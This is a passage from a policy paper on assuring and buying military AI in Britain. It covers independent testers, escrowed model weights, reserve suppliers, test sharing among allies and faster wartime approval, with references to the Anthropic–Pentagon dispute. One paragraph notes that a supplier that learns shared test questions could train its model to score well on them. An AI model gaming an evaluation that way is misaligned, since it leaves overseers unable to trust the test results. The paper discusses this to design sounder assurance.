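The Ajax programme had plenty of warnings, but they did not reach the minister in time. A tester can avoid this problem by sending the full report to a senior official outside the programme. Salaries are part of the cost of such testing, but a shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome.

CSIS suggests that the ministry buy testing from accredited companies under separate contracts, so that the developer does not choose its own tester. This would increase the supply of testers, but a company that hopes for more work may avoid giving bad news. The programme office should therefore have no say in the company's next contract. The ministry could also occasionally give the company a model with ten known faults and count how many it finds.

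Most of the people Powell and Oswald interviewed did not consider independent oversight bodies essential to assurance. But the study warned that internal assessors might judge their own work too favourably, and suggested bringing in people from industry as a check. Industry specialists could help with skills, but those who expect to return to a supplier are not fully independent either. Ajax makes it difficult to be confident in internal assessment alone.

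*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the trade association techUK, makes the stronger claim that a state has sovereignty over an AI system only if it can verify for itself what the system does. It describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an assurance failure because the two sides had no shared basis for judging whether the model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Independent tests could have helped answer that question, but they could not have settled whether a supplier may forbid a lawful use.

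### Access to weights and records

Britain could not certify the Chinook Mk3 partly because its contract did not secure the evidence about the software that certification required. For AI, CSIS recommends that suppliers leave copies of the weights, training data and settings with a neutral third party. The ministry could recover these copies if the supplier failed or refused access. CSIS also wants suppliers to disclose which base models they use and where they run them.

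Powell and Oswald add a requirement to save a copy of a system when it causes harm, so that investigators can examine the version that was in use. This would be inexpensive and very useful. If a hosted model gave a convoy the wrong route and the supplier updated the model the next day, investigators might be unable to reproduce the mistake without a saved copy.

Suppliers will charge for these rights or refuse them. CSIS acknowledges that some small firms depend on keeping their intellectual property, so strict terms could drive away the domestic companies that a ministry wants to encourage. JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models.

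Even the American government has found such access hard to get. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause for AI. After industry objected, it published a revised draft in June stating that contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. A small ally has less bargaining power and may do better to ask for notice of changes, which the March draft required in some cases, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

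A right of access can also fail in a crisis because nobody has practised using it. Once a year, the ministry's engineers should run the stored copy on their own computers and check that it gives the same answers as the model in service.

### A second supplier

Britain could reject Nimrod AEW3 because the Boeing aircraft was available, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that an army needs a similar alternative for AI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He estimated in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Even the American military, with several domestic companies to choose from, had missed President Trump's six-month deadline.

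Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. He had an obvious reason to present the change as a success and gave no test results. An army that switches models needs to know whether the new one makes more serious mistakes, as well as whether people like using it.

In the illustrative example, two full tests a year on a reserve model would add £120,000, plus the supplier's fees. Software such as Britain's Sovereign Harness should make switching easier. Staff should also use the reserve for a day every few months so they know how its drafts differ.

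The reserve is little help if the same fault or the same government can disable both models. According to Sobhan, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request in the same month that the United States restricted Anthropic's models. An ally that uses a hosted American model would therefore be safer with a downloaded reserve than with a second American service. It should also check that the two models do not come from the same base model.

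### Tests shared among allies

Austria bought the Eurofighter without flight trials of its own, assuming that other air forces had tested it. Allies could avoid this mistake by agreeing who will test what and sharing the evidence. Five countries that each test the same version of the planning model on 3,000 drafts would pay £60,000 each. If they shared the results and cost of one 3,000-draft test, and each added 600 drafts covering its own roads, vehicles and language, each would pay £24,000.

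This works only if all five use the same version and trust each other with the questions. If one country passes them to a favoured supplier, which can then train its model to do well on them, the results will be misleading. A country with a large AI industry may also be tempted to choose questions that suit its own companies. Each country should therefore keep its 600 questions secret and repeat some of the shared trials itself.

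Sharing tests could make a country newly dependent on its allies, who may withhold results or stop paying. This would be easier to overcome than the loss of a model, because a country with its own questions and testers could go back to testing alone for £60,000 a version. The greater danger is that, after ten years of relying on other countries' reports, a ministry no longer has anyone who can write a good test.

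NATO's data and AI review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence. British officials must still satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy. They could rely on an ally's test results for common tasks, but would need to test for themselves, for example, whether the model gives the correct height of a bridge on a British exercise route.

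### Testing during a war

Strict testing takes time, and in a war soldiers may die while they wait for a useful system. The German AI company Helsing argues that military approval processes are too slow for software. Its *Software-defined assurance* (2024) proposes continuous assurance, with automated tests of each update, monitoring in service, and early approval for a narrow use that the army can widen later. The company wants armed forces to openly balance speed against reliability, instead of applying the full rules in peacetime and none in wartime.

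Helsing sells military AI and would benefit from faster approval, so it should not decide how much risk soldiers accept. But its argument is sound for many uses. The planning model could start with fuel estimates, which officers can check against their own tables. Ten officers could read 300 drafts in five hours, and if they found no serious errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors was below 1 per cent. The army could then start using the model for fuel estimates while testing continued on artillery plans and intelligence.

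Officers should read a sample of the drafts that pass the automated tests, to learn how often the tests miss a fault. A wartime approval should also lapse after, say, 60 days unless someone outside the programme renews it based on field results. Otherwise an army may still be using a hastily tested model years after the emergency ends.

Helsing also recommends that the customer own the test data and simulations, even if companies develop them. A ministry could then run several suppliers' models on the same problems and keep the tests if it changed supplier. But a company that helps build a test learns what is in it. If Helsing collects the drone footage, the ministry should test Helsing's own model on footage that somebody else collected.
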